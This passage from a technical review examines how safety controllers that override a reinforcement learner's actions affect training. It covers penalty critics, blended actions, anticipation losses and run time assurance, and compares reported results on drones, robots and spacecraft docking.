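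where $c$ is a weight. If the policy proposes 20 degrees and the controller steers at 12, the loss is $64c$ and its gradient pulls the proposal down towards 12. The pull weakens in proportion to the remaining distance and vanishes at the limit, so this loss can bring a proposal to the edge of the safe set but not inside it. It also ignores the future. A fast approach that is safe now and forces a long correction five steps later has a loss of zero now.

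Their own repair is a penalty critic, a second network that estimates the discounted sum of all squared corrections that follow a proposal. The policy update combines the task critic's gradient, passed back through the projection, with the penalty critic's gradient, applied directly to the proposal. The penalty critic also provides a gradient inside the safe set, because safe proposals can lead to corrections later. In a simulated example, it moved the policy into the interior of the set.

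They ran TD3 and A2C on the pendulum, navigation and building tasks described earlier and on a quadrotor that has to hold its position, with seven training runs per configuration. The table gives TD3's average return (higher is better) at the best of four weights.

| Task | Controller in environment | Same, with takeover penalty | Differentiated projection | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
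|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Both repairs helped on every task. The penalty critic did better on three tasks, and the distance loss did better on navigation. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this difference to where the best action lies. In navigation it is usually on the edge of the safe set, so a loss that pushes actions only as far as the edge doesn't hurt performance. In the other tasks, safety and performance mostly align, and the best action is often well inside the safe set.

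In the paper's statistical tests, at least one repaired version always matched or beat the takeover penalty on return with the controller on. But on the quadrotor, the policy trained with a takeover penalty at its best weight needed 46 overrides per test episode, while the one trained with a penalty critic needed 135 for about the same return. A designer who hopes to remove the controller later would probably prefer the takeover penalty for the quadrotor.

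The differentiated versions also took roughly 3 to 12 times as long to train. Navigation was at the low end because its controller only has to check whether one action lies in a given set. In the other tasks, the controller has to make sure every state the system could reach next under possible disturbances is safe, which is a larger problem to solve and differentiate.

Most of this is unnecessary for A2C, because its update never multiplies by the derivative of the projection. A penalty critic is then equivalent to a takeover penalty in the reward. The distance loss, which Markgraf and colleagues apply to the mean of the policy's distribution, is still useful because it provides an exact gradient at every step. With a mean of 20 degrees, a limit of 12 and a weight of 0.01, that gradient is 0.16. A squared-distance penalty in the reward gives the same gradient on average, but the learner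 has to estimate it from noisy returns.

On the pendulum, A2C averaged between −7.1 and −8.0 with the distance loss at all four weights, but did no better than −25 with a takeover penalty. On the quadrotor, the penalty did better, with −50.3 against −58.6 for the distance loss. In navigation, both made A2C worse. The building results for the distance loss are hard to use because the printed figures for A2C and TD3 are identical at all four weights, which is almost certainly a copying error in one of them.

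The distance loss also takes little compute. When the safe set is convex, the gradient of the squared distance is twice the correction, so the program needs the controller's output but not its derivative. PPO could use this loss in the same form.

### Blending the two actions

Cao and colleagues avoid the zero factor by changing the controller. In their design, AutoSafe, the executed action is a weighted average of the proposal and the fallback's action:

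$$a_{\text{exec}} = (1-w)\, a_{\text{prop}} + w\, a_{\text{safe}}.$$

The weight $w$ is 0 when the system is far from danger and rises to 1 at the safety boundary. If the fallback would steer at 4 degrees and $w$ is 0.5, proposals of 15 and 30 degrees become 9.5 and 17 degrees, so the learner can distinguish them by their outcomes.

Blending alone does not ensure safety in this example, since 17 degrees is still unsafe if the limit is 12. AutoSafe therefore relies on a hard trigger that sets $w$ to 1 when its monitor detects an imminent violation, giving the fallback full control. In the experiments, the monitor checked only the state, and the safety argument was that the fallback can still recover from any state inside the boundary. Blending affects how the system approaches that boundary.

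Blending also reduces exploration before the controller takes over fully. If the learner's proposals have variance $\Sigma$, the executed actions have variance $(1-w)^2 \Sigma$, which is a quarter of the original at $w = 0.5$ and one percent at $w = 0.9$. The gradient shrinks as well, since the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposal is $1-w$. At $w = 1$ the variance and the gradient are both zero, as they are in a takeover without blending.

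A PPO learner would need more data as $w$ grows. If the reward changes in proportion to the executed action and the noise comes from later rewards, a gradient scaled by $1-w$ needs $1/(1-w)^2$ times as many samples to be distinguishable from the noise. That is 4 times as many at $w = 0.5$ and 100 times as many at $w = 0.9$. Blending therefore makes the signal weaken gradually instead of disappearing abruptly, and it helps most when $w$ is usually small.

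Cao and colleagues derive the weight from a limit on risk. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the safety margin under the learner's proposals, $m_{\text{safe}}$ the margin under the fallback's action, and $\beta$ a number that grows as the tolerated probability of an unsafe action shrinks. If the margin changes linearly between the two actions, the smallest sufficient weight is

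$$w^* = \frac{\beta\sigma - \mu}{m_{\text{safe}} - \mu + \beta\sigma},$$

or zero if the numerator is negative. With $\mu = 0.1$, $\sigma = 0.1$, $m_{\text{safe}} = 0.5$ and a tolerance of 5 percent ($\beta \approx 1.64$), $w^*$ is 0.11. Doubling the learner's randomness raises it to 0.31.

They judge these quantities too unreliable to estimate during training, so the working version uses a fixed curve with the same general shape. With $m$ as the safety margin, scaled to run from 1 in the safe interior to 0 at the boundary,

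$$w = \frac{e^{p(1-m)} - 1}{e^{p} - 1}.$$

The policy network outputs the sharpness $p$, which lies between 1 and 25, and training adjusts it together with the policy. Halfway to the boundary, $w$ is 0.38 for $p = 1$ and about 0.000004 for $p = 25$, so near $p = 25$ the blend is close to an ordinary last-moment switch. In the cart-pole experiments, $p$ rose when the task required positions that the fallback steers away from.

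The base algorithm was SAC, which is off-policy. Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with seven alternatives on four simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. The most informative comparison is with SimplexRL, which has the same monitor and fallback but switches abruptly between learner and fallback. Another alternative projects actions using a control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast the system may approach the boundary. The other five were SAC without a controller, two ways of combining a learned action with a fallback's, and two methods that discourage violations through the training objective. Each cell below gives the return, then the number of safety violations.

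| Task | AutoSafe | SimplexRL | Barrier projection | SAC, no controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 478; 0 | 385; 0 | 448; 44 | 479; 74 |
| Blood glucose | −131; 0 | −124; 0 | −143; 13 | −155; 24 |
| Quadrotor | 741; 0 | 18; 50 | 132; 877 | 1; 2,437 |
| Four-legged robot | 2,015; 0 | 1,881; 0.2 | 13; 17,502 | 602; 1,896 |

The barrier projection is a weak baseline. Cao and colleagues report that its optimization problem was sensitive to parameters and often had no solution near the boundary, so we can conclude little about projection in general from its results. AutoSafe beat SimplexRL, which is a fair baseline, by a wide margin on the quadrotor task and lost to it narrowly on the glucose task.

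On the four-legged robot, the result depends on when the fallback takes full control. The table's figures for this robot and the quadrotor match those for a takeover threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0, when the fallback takes over latest, AutoSafe earned a reward of 3,485 on the four-legged robot and the hard switch earned 1,559, each with about one violation per run. With a threshold of 0.75, the hard switch earned more than AutoSafe, 1,970 compared with 1,479. The fallback alone earned 1,417. The quadrotor result depends less on the threshold, because AutoSafe stayed far ahead at every setting that left the learner some control.

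A smaller experiment isolates the conflict between task and fallback. The fallback always steers the cart to position 0, while the learner has to reach 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres. With the hard switch, interventions fell at first, but levelled off for the two offset targets after about 20,000 steps while the critic's error rose. With blending, the average weight kept falling. Cao and colleagues attribute the stall to abrupt changes in the data that the critic cannot fit, which would support the earlier concern about abrupt corrections. But blending also removes action aliasing at every step where $w$ is below 1, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

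They also trained AutoSafe on a physical cart-pole. A Raspberry Pi, a small computer, ran the policy 50 times per second, and a remote workstation sent it updated parameters. Over three runs, the return rose and the average weight fell while the system stayed safe. This shows that the design works outside simulation, but no other method ran on the hardware, so we don't know whether a hard switch would have done as well.

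### Why the controller's steps do not fit in the batch

No gradient passes through a controller that has taken over completely. But the learner still has a record of the controller competently handling a situation the learner had handled badly, and it seems wasteful not to use that record in PPO.

PPO can't treat the controller's steps as on-policy data, because crediting the executed action biases the gradient, as the crossing example showed. Importance weights, the learner's probability of an action divided by the controller's, would correct this in principle. If the controller always brakes and the learner would brake with probability 0.1, the weight is 0.1 for one step and 0.00001 for a five-step takeover. These weights are correct, but they're so small that they leave almost nothing to learn from. If actions are continuous and the controller is deterministic, the ratio isn't defined.

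An imitation loss is a separate term that raises the log-probability of the controller's action wherever the controller stepped in, without estimating the return from these steps. At the crossing where the learner proposes "wait" with probability 0.1, each override pushes the logit of "wait" up by 0.9 times the weight of the loss, regardless of the reward and the baseline. The term shrinks as the learner triggers fewer overrides and disappears when it triggers none. If the fallback is overcautious, the learner can therefore still find a better action later, such as creeping forward.

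It works badly with a hidden constraint. Suppose again that a van hides a pedestrian on one visit in five. The reward favours "go" by 0.56, while the imitation loss, with weight $c$, pulls towards "wait" after every override. The two balance when the probability of proposing "go" is

$$\frac{0.56}{0.56 + 0.2c}.$$

With $c = 1$ the learner settles at 74 percent. Its average reward drops from 0.86 to 0.71, and without the controller it would still hit a pedestrian on about 15 percent of visits. A takeover penalty at least makes the learner choose one of the two behaviours consistently.

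### PPO with an anticipation loss

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, combine both kinds of remedy with PPO on a simulated four-legged robot. Their controller learns what is dangerous. A set of networks, the safety critic, predicts whether the robot will stay upright for the next 25 steps, or half a second. If a proposal would lower the predicted safety too much, the filter moves it in the direction $g$ in which predicted safety rises fastest. With $k$ as the amount by which the proposal falls short of the requirement, the executed action is

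$$a_{\text{exec}} = a_{\text{prop}} + \frac{k}{\lVert g \rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda_s}\, g.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the disagreement among the networks and $\lambda_s$ is a constant. The program has only one constraint, so it needs no optimization solver.

In the steering example, suppose predicted safety falls by 0.1 per degree, so $g = -0.1$, and a proposal of 20 degrees falls short of the safety requirement by 0.8. If the networks agree, the correction is 8 degrees and the vehicle steers at 12. If they disagree enough that $\sigma^2/\lambda_s = 0.01$, the correction is halved and the vehicle steers at 16. The filter enforces its requirement less strictly where the prediction is uncertain, although a deliberately pessimistic average of the networks' predictions partly compensates for this. Disagreement also preserves part of the gradient. When the networks fully agree, a small change in the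 proposal has no effect on the executed action, but with this much disagreement half of the change carries through to it, as with AutoSafe at $w = 0.5$.

The anticipation loss is the squared distance between the mean of the policy and the filtered action:

$$\lVert \mu_\theta(s) - a_{\text{exec}} \rVert^2.$$

Suppose the mean is 20 degrees, the policy draws 22, and the filter, with its networks in agreement, returns 12. The loss is (20 − 12)² = 64, and it pulls the mean towards 12. This loss is added to PPO's usual objective with its own weight, so the controller's action is a target for the policy and is never treated as one of its samples. The loss is close to the distance loss that Markgraf and colleagues applied to A2C, except that they filter the mean and Ju and colleagues filter the sampled proposal. Ju and colleagues give a second reason for the loss, specific to their filter. The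 direction $g$ comes from a linear approximation around the proposal, so large corrections are less accurate than small ones.

PPO discards old data, which would be a problem for the safety critic because falls become rare as the policy improves. The program therefore stores safe and unsafe experience in two buffers and draws a fixed share of each of the critic's training batches from each buffer. This lets the critic keep learning from old failures while the policy is still trained on-policy. Because the critic needs examples of falls, the robot has to fall during training, so the controller can limit failures but cannot rule them out from the start.

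The tests disturbed the robot with random noise in its actions or sudden pushes to its body, on flat and uneven ground. The method had the highest success rates across these conditions. PPO alone failed quickly under action noise, and PPO with a learned barrier function that looks one step ahead performed between the two. Predicting 50 steps ahead instead of 25 tended to make the filter too cautious and lowered the return.

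The evidence for the anticipation loss is weak. The competing methods differ from the full method in the safety critic, the filter and the loss, and none of the main experiments removes only the loss. The filter also stayed on during testing, so much of the robustness may come from the filter rather than from what the policy learned. A2C's results with the distance loss are better evidence that a term like this can help an on-policy learner, though they come from a task with a single action.

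### Replay buffers and learned models

An off-policy learner can store the controller's steps in its replay buffer, as RLIF and the scheduler for robot arms do, so one rescue from a skid can be used in hundreds of updates. The program still has to keep the critic from overvaluing the actions that the controller blocked.

A model that predicts the next state can also learn from any executed action and its outcome, without assigning a value to either. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train such a model from the log and then train a safety filter inside it. The filter must avoid both failures and regions where the model's predictions are uncertain. As filtered runs in the real environment add data, the model becomes reliable over a larger region and the filter blocks fewer actions.

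They tested this on a cart-pole that has to reach a goal near its limits and on a two-legged walking robot, with ten random seeds. The method had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than the methods they compared it with, and at most one per seed on the cart-pole. On the walker, its return matched a PPO variant that penalizes violations, but a model-based learner without any safety mechanism got higher returns on both tasks. The control policy trains on both real and model-generated data and does not depend on PPO. The idea would still suit PPO, because a learner that acts inside a model produces fresh data from its current policy at every update. Those data are on-policy even if a controller took most of the real steps used to train the model, but they are only as good as the model.

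### Short corrections in language-model training

The strongest result for mixing outside actions into on-policy training comes from work on language models that isn't about safety. In *MINTRL*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics and programming problems. The policy writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and receives a reward based on whether the answer is correct.

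During the first phase of training, a second model checks the answer while the policy is writing it. For mathematics, it reviews up to four chunks of 512 tokens. If it finds a mistake, the program deletes everything from the first wrong step onwards, the second model writes at most 64 tokens in its place, and the policy continues from there. After a preset period, training continues without the second model and uses only the policy's own answers.

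Chen and colleagues avoid importance weights because the ratios multiply along the answer and become unstable even when only a few tokens come from outside. They use a regression instead. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy before the update, $y$ an answer to problem $x$, and $\hat V(x)$ the average reward of answers that the policy wrote without help. The update fits

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} \approx r(x,y) - \hat V(x),$$

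where $\beta$ controls how far the policy may move. If the policy alone solves a problem one time in four, a corrected answer that turns out right has a target of 0.75, and one that turns out wrong has a target of −0.25. With $\beta = 1$, the first should become about twice as likely. The target is the same whoever wrote the tokens, so the program never has to divide by the second model's probabilities. In the better-performing version, a constant replaces $\log \pi_t$ for the inserted tokens, because the old policy may consider them so unlikely that the regression would hardly let them grow.

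This objective would need changes before it could be used for a vehicle. In text generation, the tokens fully determine the next state, so an answer's reward reflects the choices made in it. In traffic, the outcome also depends on chance, so a regression on whole episodes would attribute good or bad luck to the learner's actions.

The gains were larger for the weaker model. With this method, a policy with 1.7 billion parameters solved 35 percent of competition mathematics problems, against 18 percent with GRPO, a standard on-policy variant of PPO that compares each answer with others to the same problem. Training the policy to imitate whole answers from the second model before applying GRPO gave 25 percent. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 56 percent, against 53 percent with GRPO. These scores come from the checkpoint with the best average on the same benchmarks, which inflates the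 results of every method somewhat.

Training reward was also higher than with GRPO, and the policy's token choices stayed considerably more varied. A plausible reason is that the second model supplies only a short passage, and the policy then explores its own continuations from a point it would seldom have reached on its own.

Results were best when the second model wrote about 2 to 4 percent of the tokens. Heavier intervention reduced the gain and eventually made the policy worse than one trained without intervention.

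Safety overrides have a different purpose from these corrections. The second model steers towards a correct solution, so its corrections lead to states from which the policy can earn the reward, and the policy is back in control within 64 tokens. A safety controller steers away from harm. It may leave the vehicle standing in front of an obstacle, where the policy can earn little reward, and it may stay in control for as long as the danger lasts. It can also take a far larger share of the steps, as in the quadrotor benchmark. Finally, a program can delete faulty reasoning, but a vehicle that has passed the side road can only get back to it by reversing. A controller that reversed to a point before the junction and then immediately handed back control would be closest to the corrections that helped the language models.

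## Measured effects on learning speed, final performance and safety without the controller

A distance loss, a penalty critic or a blended controller is worth the extra work only if overrides do real harm, and in the long run they may do none. Oh and colleagues prove that under an ideal controller, a learner can eventually perform as well as the best policy that never breaks the safety constraint. Most experiments also suggest that a well-designed controller need not lower the final return. Results vary much more on how quickly the learner reaches that return and how it behaves after the controller is removed.

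### A guarantee about the end of learning

The theorem is about a perfect safety filter $f$. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states from which the system can stay safe forever, and let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the set of actions in state $s$ that are certain to keep the system in $\Omega^*$. The filter leaves a proposed action unchanged if it is in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ and otherwise replaces it with one that is.

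If every episode starts in $\Omega^*$, the agent never leaves it while training under such a filter. An algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment. The main result is that if a policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered environment, then the policy and the filter together achieve a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's in the original environment.

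The proof compares two equations for the best achievable value. In the filtered environment,

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A}\Big[ r(s,f(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,V(s') \Big],$$

and in the original environment, restricted to safe actions,

$$V(s) = \max_{a' \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big[ r(s,a') + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,V(s') \Big].$$

In the first equation, the learner may propose any action, but only $f(s,a)$ reaches the environment. Safe proposals pass through unchanged and unsafe ones are replaced with safe ones, so the actions that can be executed are exactly those in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$, and both maxima are taken over the same set. With a discount factor below 1, such an equation has only one bounded solution, so the optimal values are equal. The learned policy also gets the same return in both settings because the executed actions are the same.

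The conditions rule out many real controllers. On the road with the obstacle, the controller that takes over at step 5 blocks the safe action of driving on to the junction, so the learner cannot reach the best safe policy. The filter must also follow a fixed rule, so a curriculum that changes the controller during training meets the condition only after the last change. The proof assumes that the learner sees the full state, which excludes hidden constraints. The filter must also stay on after training.

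The convergence theorem of Oh and colleagues does not limit how long learning can take. It is compatible even with the delay faced by the steering policy whose mean was eight degrees past the limit, which got one allowed proposal in about 31,600. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm still explores enough in the filtered environment. Their examples of algorithms it covers are tabular Q-learning, a classical actor-critic method and the idealized procedure behind SAC, but not PPO with a neural network. A stalled run like those on CartPole therefore does not contradict the theorem.

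### Two tasks for a simulated car

To test the theorem, Oh and colleagues trained SAC on a simulated two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Circle task, the car earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. In the Goal task, it has to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or the wall. They ran each method with five random seeds.

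One study compared two filters with the same learned fallback policy. The first uses a learned estimate of how safe the proposed action is. The second simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allows the action only if the car stops safely. This rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some because its estimates contain errors, but fewer than either ordinary SAC, with episodes that ended at any violation, or constrained policy optimization, neither of which used a filter.

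On Circle, SAC with the rollout-based filter learned substantially faster than every other method and reached a higher return. On Goal, both filters led to about the same return as ordinary SAC, with little gain in learning speed. Oh and colleagues suggest that the layout explains the difference. A car that tries to go faster around the circle keeps running into the wall, so the filter prevents much wasted driving, whereas the path to the goal is often clear.

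The value-based filter brought no comparable gain on Circle, although it used the same fallback, so the benefit depended on how well the filter judged the proposals as well as on having a filter. The comparison also leaves out the data needed to train the filter. Its safety policy trained for 2 million steps, while the task policies trained for 100,000 on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. An engineer can reuse one filter for many tasks in the same environment, but for a single task it takes far more data than it saves. Because SAC is off-policy, the experiment is only indirect evidence about PPO.

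*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies the same method to robots that compete in games. It keeps one filter in place during both training and deployment. The policies learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides because overrides put them at a disadvantage during training.

### PPO on a simulated drone

The most informative on-policy experiment is in *Safety Filtering While Training* by Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), who trained PPO to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, around a figure-eight in five seconds. The drone receives up to 1 point per step for staying close to the path, so a perfect flight of 250 steps earns 250. Because the allowed space is 5 percent smaller than the path, the drone cannot follow the path exactly without breaking the constraint.

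The safety controller is a model predictive safety filter. At every step it searches for a sequence of 20 actions that stays within all limits, ends in a region known to be safe, and has a first action as close as possible to the one the learner proposed. The drone executes that first action. The training program logs the proposed action, as PPO requires.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested every combination of three changes to training, with five seeds each. The first was filtering the agent's actions. The second was a takeover penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction. The third was a safe reset, which uses the filter to discard starting states from which no sequence of actions can keep the system safe, such as when a drone starts just inside the boundary, flying outwards at full speed.

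Filtering cut constraint violations during training to nearly zero, especially when combined with safe resets. The penalty also reduced violations, made the flight smoother and raised the return. The improvement in learning speed highlighted in the study came from the safe resets. Resets don't involve overriding the agent's actions, so part of the controller's apparent benefit comes from better starting states.

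Learners with filtering and safe resets reached 80 percent of their final return ten times faster than the standard learner, and passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer interactions with the environment. However, each step of the full method took about five times as long to compute. If both comparisons count steps, the full method would need about half the standard learner's wall-clock time on the first measure and about twice as much on the second. A return of 200 is also the standard learner's final return when it flies with the filter on, so the second comparison measures how long that learner takes to reach its final performance.

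The next table shows the final policies for several penalties. For the standard learners, the penalty is a fixed deduction for each violation, and for the filtered learners, it is the weight on the squared correction.

| Training | Penalty | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Standard | 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
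| Filtered, safe resets | 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filtered, safe resets | 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filtered, safe resets | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filtered, safe resets | 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

With the filter on, the best filtered learner beat the best standard one by less than 4 points, while individual results had a standard deviation of about 14. Filtering's clear advantage is safety during training. The remaining 0.22 percent of violations occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let the filter exceed the limits slightly when it found no other solution.

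They then trained policies in a more detailed simulator with random disturbances and flew them on real drones. With the filter on, each drone had to complete a figure-eight twice in 15 seconds, for at most 375 points. The standard policy averaged 263.5 over five flights. A standard policy trained with a violation penalty of 1 averaged 311.7, and the best filtered policy averaged 316.1, so a penalty alone gave nearly all of the improvement. Violations occurred on 47.7 percent of training steps for the standard policy, 14.3 percent for the penalized one and 6.3 percent for the best filtered one. The filter added only about 13 percent to the time per step because the simulator was slow, and with a slow simulator, needing fewer interactions also saves time.

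### Dependence on the controller

The two collapses in the table, to returns of 11.2 and 31.2, show what engineers call dependence on a safety controller. With the filter on, the policy trained at a weight of 0.1 earns about 0.85 per step. At that rate, it would collect a return of 11.2 in 13 steps, or about a quarter of a second of flight.

The cause is the learning signal, not a lack of skill at the task. Because of action aliasing, the tracking reward barely distinguishes one corrected proposal from another, so the incentive to propose safe actions comes mainly from the penalty. If the squared correction is 0.1, a penalty weight of 0.1 deducts 0.01 from a step that can earn up to 1, which is too small to have much influence. A weight of 10 deducts 1, the most that step can earn.

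At a weight of 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, but removing the filter raised the standard deviation from 14 to 50, so some flights still went badly. Every policy in the experiment also broke constraints without the filter, so a high return does not prove that a policy is safe on its own. Larger penalties did lead to fewer violations.

The standard learners had the reverse mismatch and lost between 8 and 22 points with the filter on, depending on the violation penalty, because they had never learned to fly with it. A policy that keeps pushing against a filter it did not train with produces jerky corrections, which engineers call chattering. Both kinds of learner did at least as well in the system they trained in as in the other.

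Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, set out to avoid dependence with PPO. Their filter uses a control barrier function $h$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and requires that

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

If $h$ is the distance to an obstacle and $\alpha$ is 1 per second, a robot 10 metres away may approach at no more than 10 metres per second, and one 5 metres away at no more than 5. The allowed command closest to the proposed one has an explicit formula, so training needs no optimization solver. A second term in the reward favours proposals that already satisfy the condition.

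Yang and colleagues report faster convergence and safer exploration. Their trained policy then ran without a filter on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. They wanted to avoid using a filter on the robot because humanoids have limited computing time and noisy state estimates. Their mathematical guarantee covers only the filtered motion during training, provided the simulator's time steps are short enough. The evidence for the trained policy on its own is experimental. SAILR's bound covers the policy without its controller, but it is too loose to guarantee much in practice.

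### A large comparison with run time assurance

Aerospace engineers call this kind of safety controller run time assurance. In 2022, Hamilton, Dunlap, Johnson and Hobbs trained 880 learners to measure its effects, and published the results in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. The pendulum task was so easy that PPO succeeded with or without a controller. In the two harder tasks, one in two dimensions and the other in three, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and has to dock with it slowly, under a speed limit that drops as it gets closer.

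One type of controller switched to a backup policy when the spacecraft was about to leave the safe set. Another made the smallest correction that satisfied a barrier condition, which is a form of projection. Each type had two versions: one used a safe set defined in advance, and the other simulated the backup policy to decide what was safe. Every configuration was run with ten seeds.

The table gives PPO's results in two dimensions for the controllers with a safe set defined in advance. For learners that trained without a controller, "on" means they were tested with the projecting controller.

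| Training | Docked, controller on | Docked, controller off | Unsafe steps per episode, controller off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controller, no penalty | 61% | 37% | 126 |
| No controller, penalty for violations | 68% | 69% | 1.2 |
| Projection, no penalty | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| Projection, takeover penalty | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| Backup, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Backup, takeover penalty | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |

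Learners trained with projection and no penalty showed the clearest dependence, with their docking rate falling from 96 to 23 percent when the controller was removed. Learners trained with the backup controller and no penalty docked almost as often without it, but they broke the speed limit on 155 steps per episode because they had relied on the controller to enforce the limit.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a controller always carries a risk of dependence, that dependence varies with the random seed, and that penalties make it less likely. They test for dependence by looking for a large drop in performance when the controller is turned off. This test is too simple, because a controller can also help a policy that has never trained with one. In the version that simulated the backup policy, PPO learners trained with neither controller nor penalty docked in 73 percent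 of episodes with the controller and 27 percent without it. Learners trained with that controller fell from 92 to 34 percent, which is not a much larger drop. The drone results are clearer evidence of dependence, because the standard policies there improved when the filter was turned off, while two of the policies trained with the filter collapsed.

According to Hamilton and colleagues, the most effective configuration overall was training without a controller but with a penalty for violations, followed by training with a controller and a takeover penalty. In the docking tasks, however, the takeover penalty was only 0.001 per step, while the penalty for exceeding the maximum speed without a controller was at least 0.1. Even with the takeover penalty, the projecting controller corrected its learners on about 199 steps per episode, which deducted about 0.2 in total, compared with a reward of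 1 for docking. A larger penalty might have made these learners safe without the controller, as it partly did for the drone.

The comparison is also noisier than its size suggests. For each docking task, the results list learners trained with a violation penalty and no controller four times, once beside each controller. All four results should be about equal when the learners are tested without a controller, but in two dimensions they docked in 68, 69, 93 and 76 percent of episodes. A gap of 20 points between two configurations could therefore be mostly chance.

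Hamilton and colleagues also found that PPO gained more from a controller than SAC did. Their explanation is that PPO mainly repeats what its current policy does, so a controller that guides it towards success gives it more successful attempts to learn from. SAC has a bonus for trying new actions, and near the boundary it keeps assigning value to actions that the controller never executes. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can hardly confirm it, because SAC almost never docked under any configuration and the designers had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind.

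The evidence is much firmer that logging the executed action instead of the proposed one harms PPO. With this logging, PPO docked in at most 3 percent of episodes under any controller. On the pendulum, its average return without the controller fell from 988 to 307, while SAC's stayed at about 984. These results agree with the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues and add tasks on which the damage to PPO was even greater.

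There seems to be no strict replication of the study. A later experiment in *Learning When to Act* (2026) removed a run time assurance controller from a learner that chooses both a control input and how long to hold it. With the controller, the policy needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps per episode and stayed in a small region of high reward, whereas without it the policy moved through a wider region and earned less per step. The controller was part of the deployed system and let the learner safely hold inputs for longer, so dependence on it is intended in this kind of design.

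### Why the results differ

The speedup from a controller depends first on how many steps the learner would waste without it. Suppose a goal is 20 steps away, a crash ends the episode, and one in ten proposed actions would cause a crash. Without a controller, the learner reaches the goal in 12 percent of episodes, or about 14 times per 1,000 steps. A controller that prevents the crashes without slowing progress raises this to 50 times. In the earlier calculation, overriding one step in ten meant the learner needed roughly 1.2 times as much data, which is a small loss compared with this gain. If only one proposed action in a hundred is unsafe, the learner reaches the goal 45 times per 1,000 steps on its own, so a controller can add little.

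The difference between Circle and Goal fits this pattern, and so do the longer episodes that shields caused in mazes with rare rewards. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar benefit in a grid world with an opponent, where a shielded PPO learner could learn the task without first learning to escape by trial and error. In the stabilization tasks of Krasowski and colleagues, learners with a controller did better at the start of training and converged about as fast as learners without one, or faster. The researchers attribute part of this to the smaller set of actions left to explore, but note that a learner can also find out how its environment works from unsafe actions.

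The effect also depends on whether safe behaviour is good behaviour in the task. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested shields built from logical rules on a mine pump and on Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine. On the mine pump, strict adherence to one rule appeared to speed up convergence, which the paper attributes to the rule's close match with the reward. In Seaquest, even learners with a suboptimal shield learned faster and scored higher than a learner without one. With some of the weaker shields, PPO still spent more time outside the safe region than it did without a shield, probably because the better players survived longer, so a violation count can rise because the learner has improved.

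The amount of risk the controller permits also matters. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a shield that can permit a limited amount of risk. It limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. With each action, the learner also chooses how much risk to allow in each possible next state. With a limit of 5 percent and two equally likely next states, it might allow 8 percent in one and 2 percent in the other. The shield ensures that the average stays within the limit and that no state is assigned less than the lowest risk achievable there.

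Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show that the best policy under this shield comes close to the best policy that keeps to the overall budget, provided the shield's estimates of the lowest achievable risk are accurate. However, the learner has to choose how to divide the budget as well as which action to take, and this larger set of choices may take longer to explore.

A controller that blocks safe actions can prevent an agent from doing the task, and then neither penalties nor careful logging will help it learn. In Hamilton and colleagues' docking tests, the projecting controller corrected penalty-trained policies on 135 steps per episode, although without it those policies broke the speed limit on only about one. In three dimensions, the version that simulated its backup policy intervened at nearly every step. Policies that docked in 80 percent of episodes on their own docked in 3 percent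 with this controller, and PPO learned almost nothing when trained with it.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the comparison learner was set up. When Hamilton and colleagues reran earlier studies with the original code, they found that the safe methods often had easier starting states or better-tuned settings, and that the standard learners had to recover from states that should have ended the episode. After they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. The drone experiment also gives the filtered learner easier starting states in training, through its safe resets, and continues the standard learner's episodes after a violation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the resets separately and used the same starting states for every final evaluation, so they are open about the first advantage. They kept the episodes going because, without filtering, PPO failed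 to converge when a violation ended the episode. A standard learner that also started only from safe states would be the fairest comparison for the filter's effect on learning speed.
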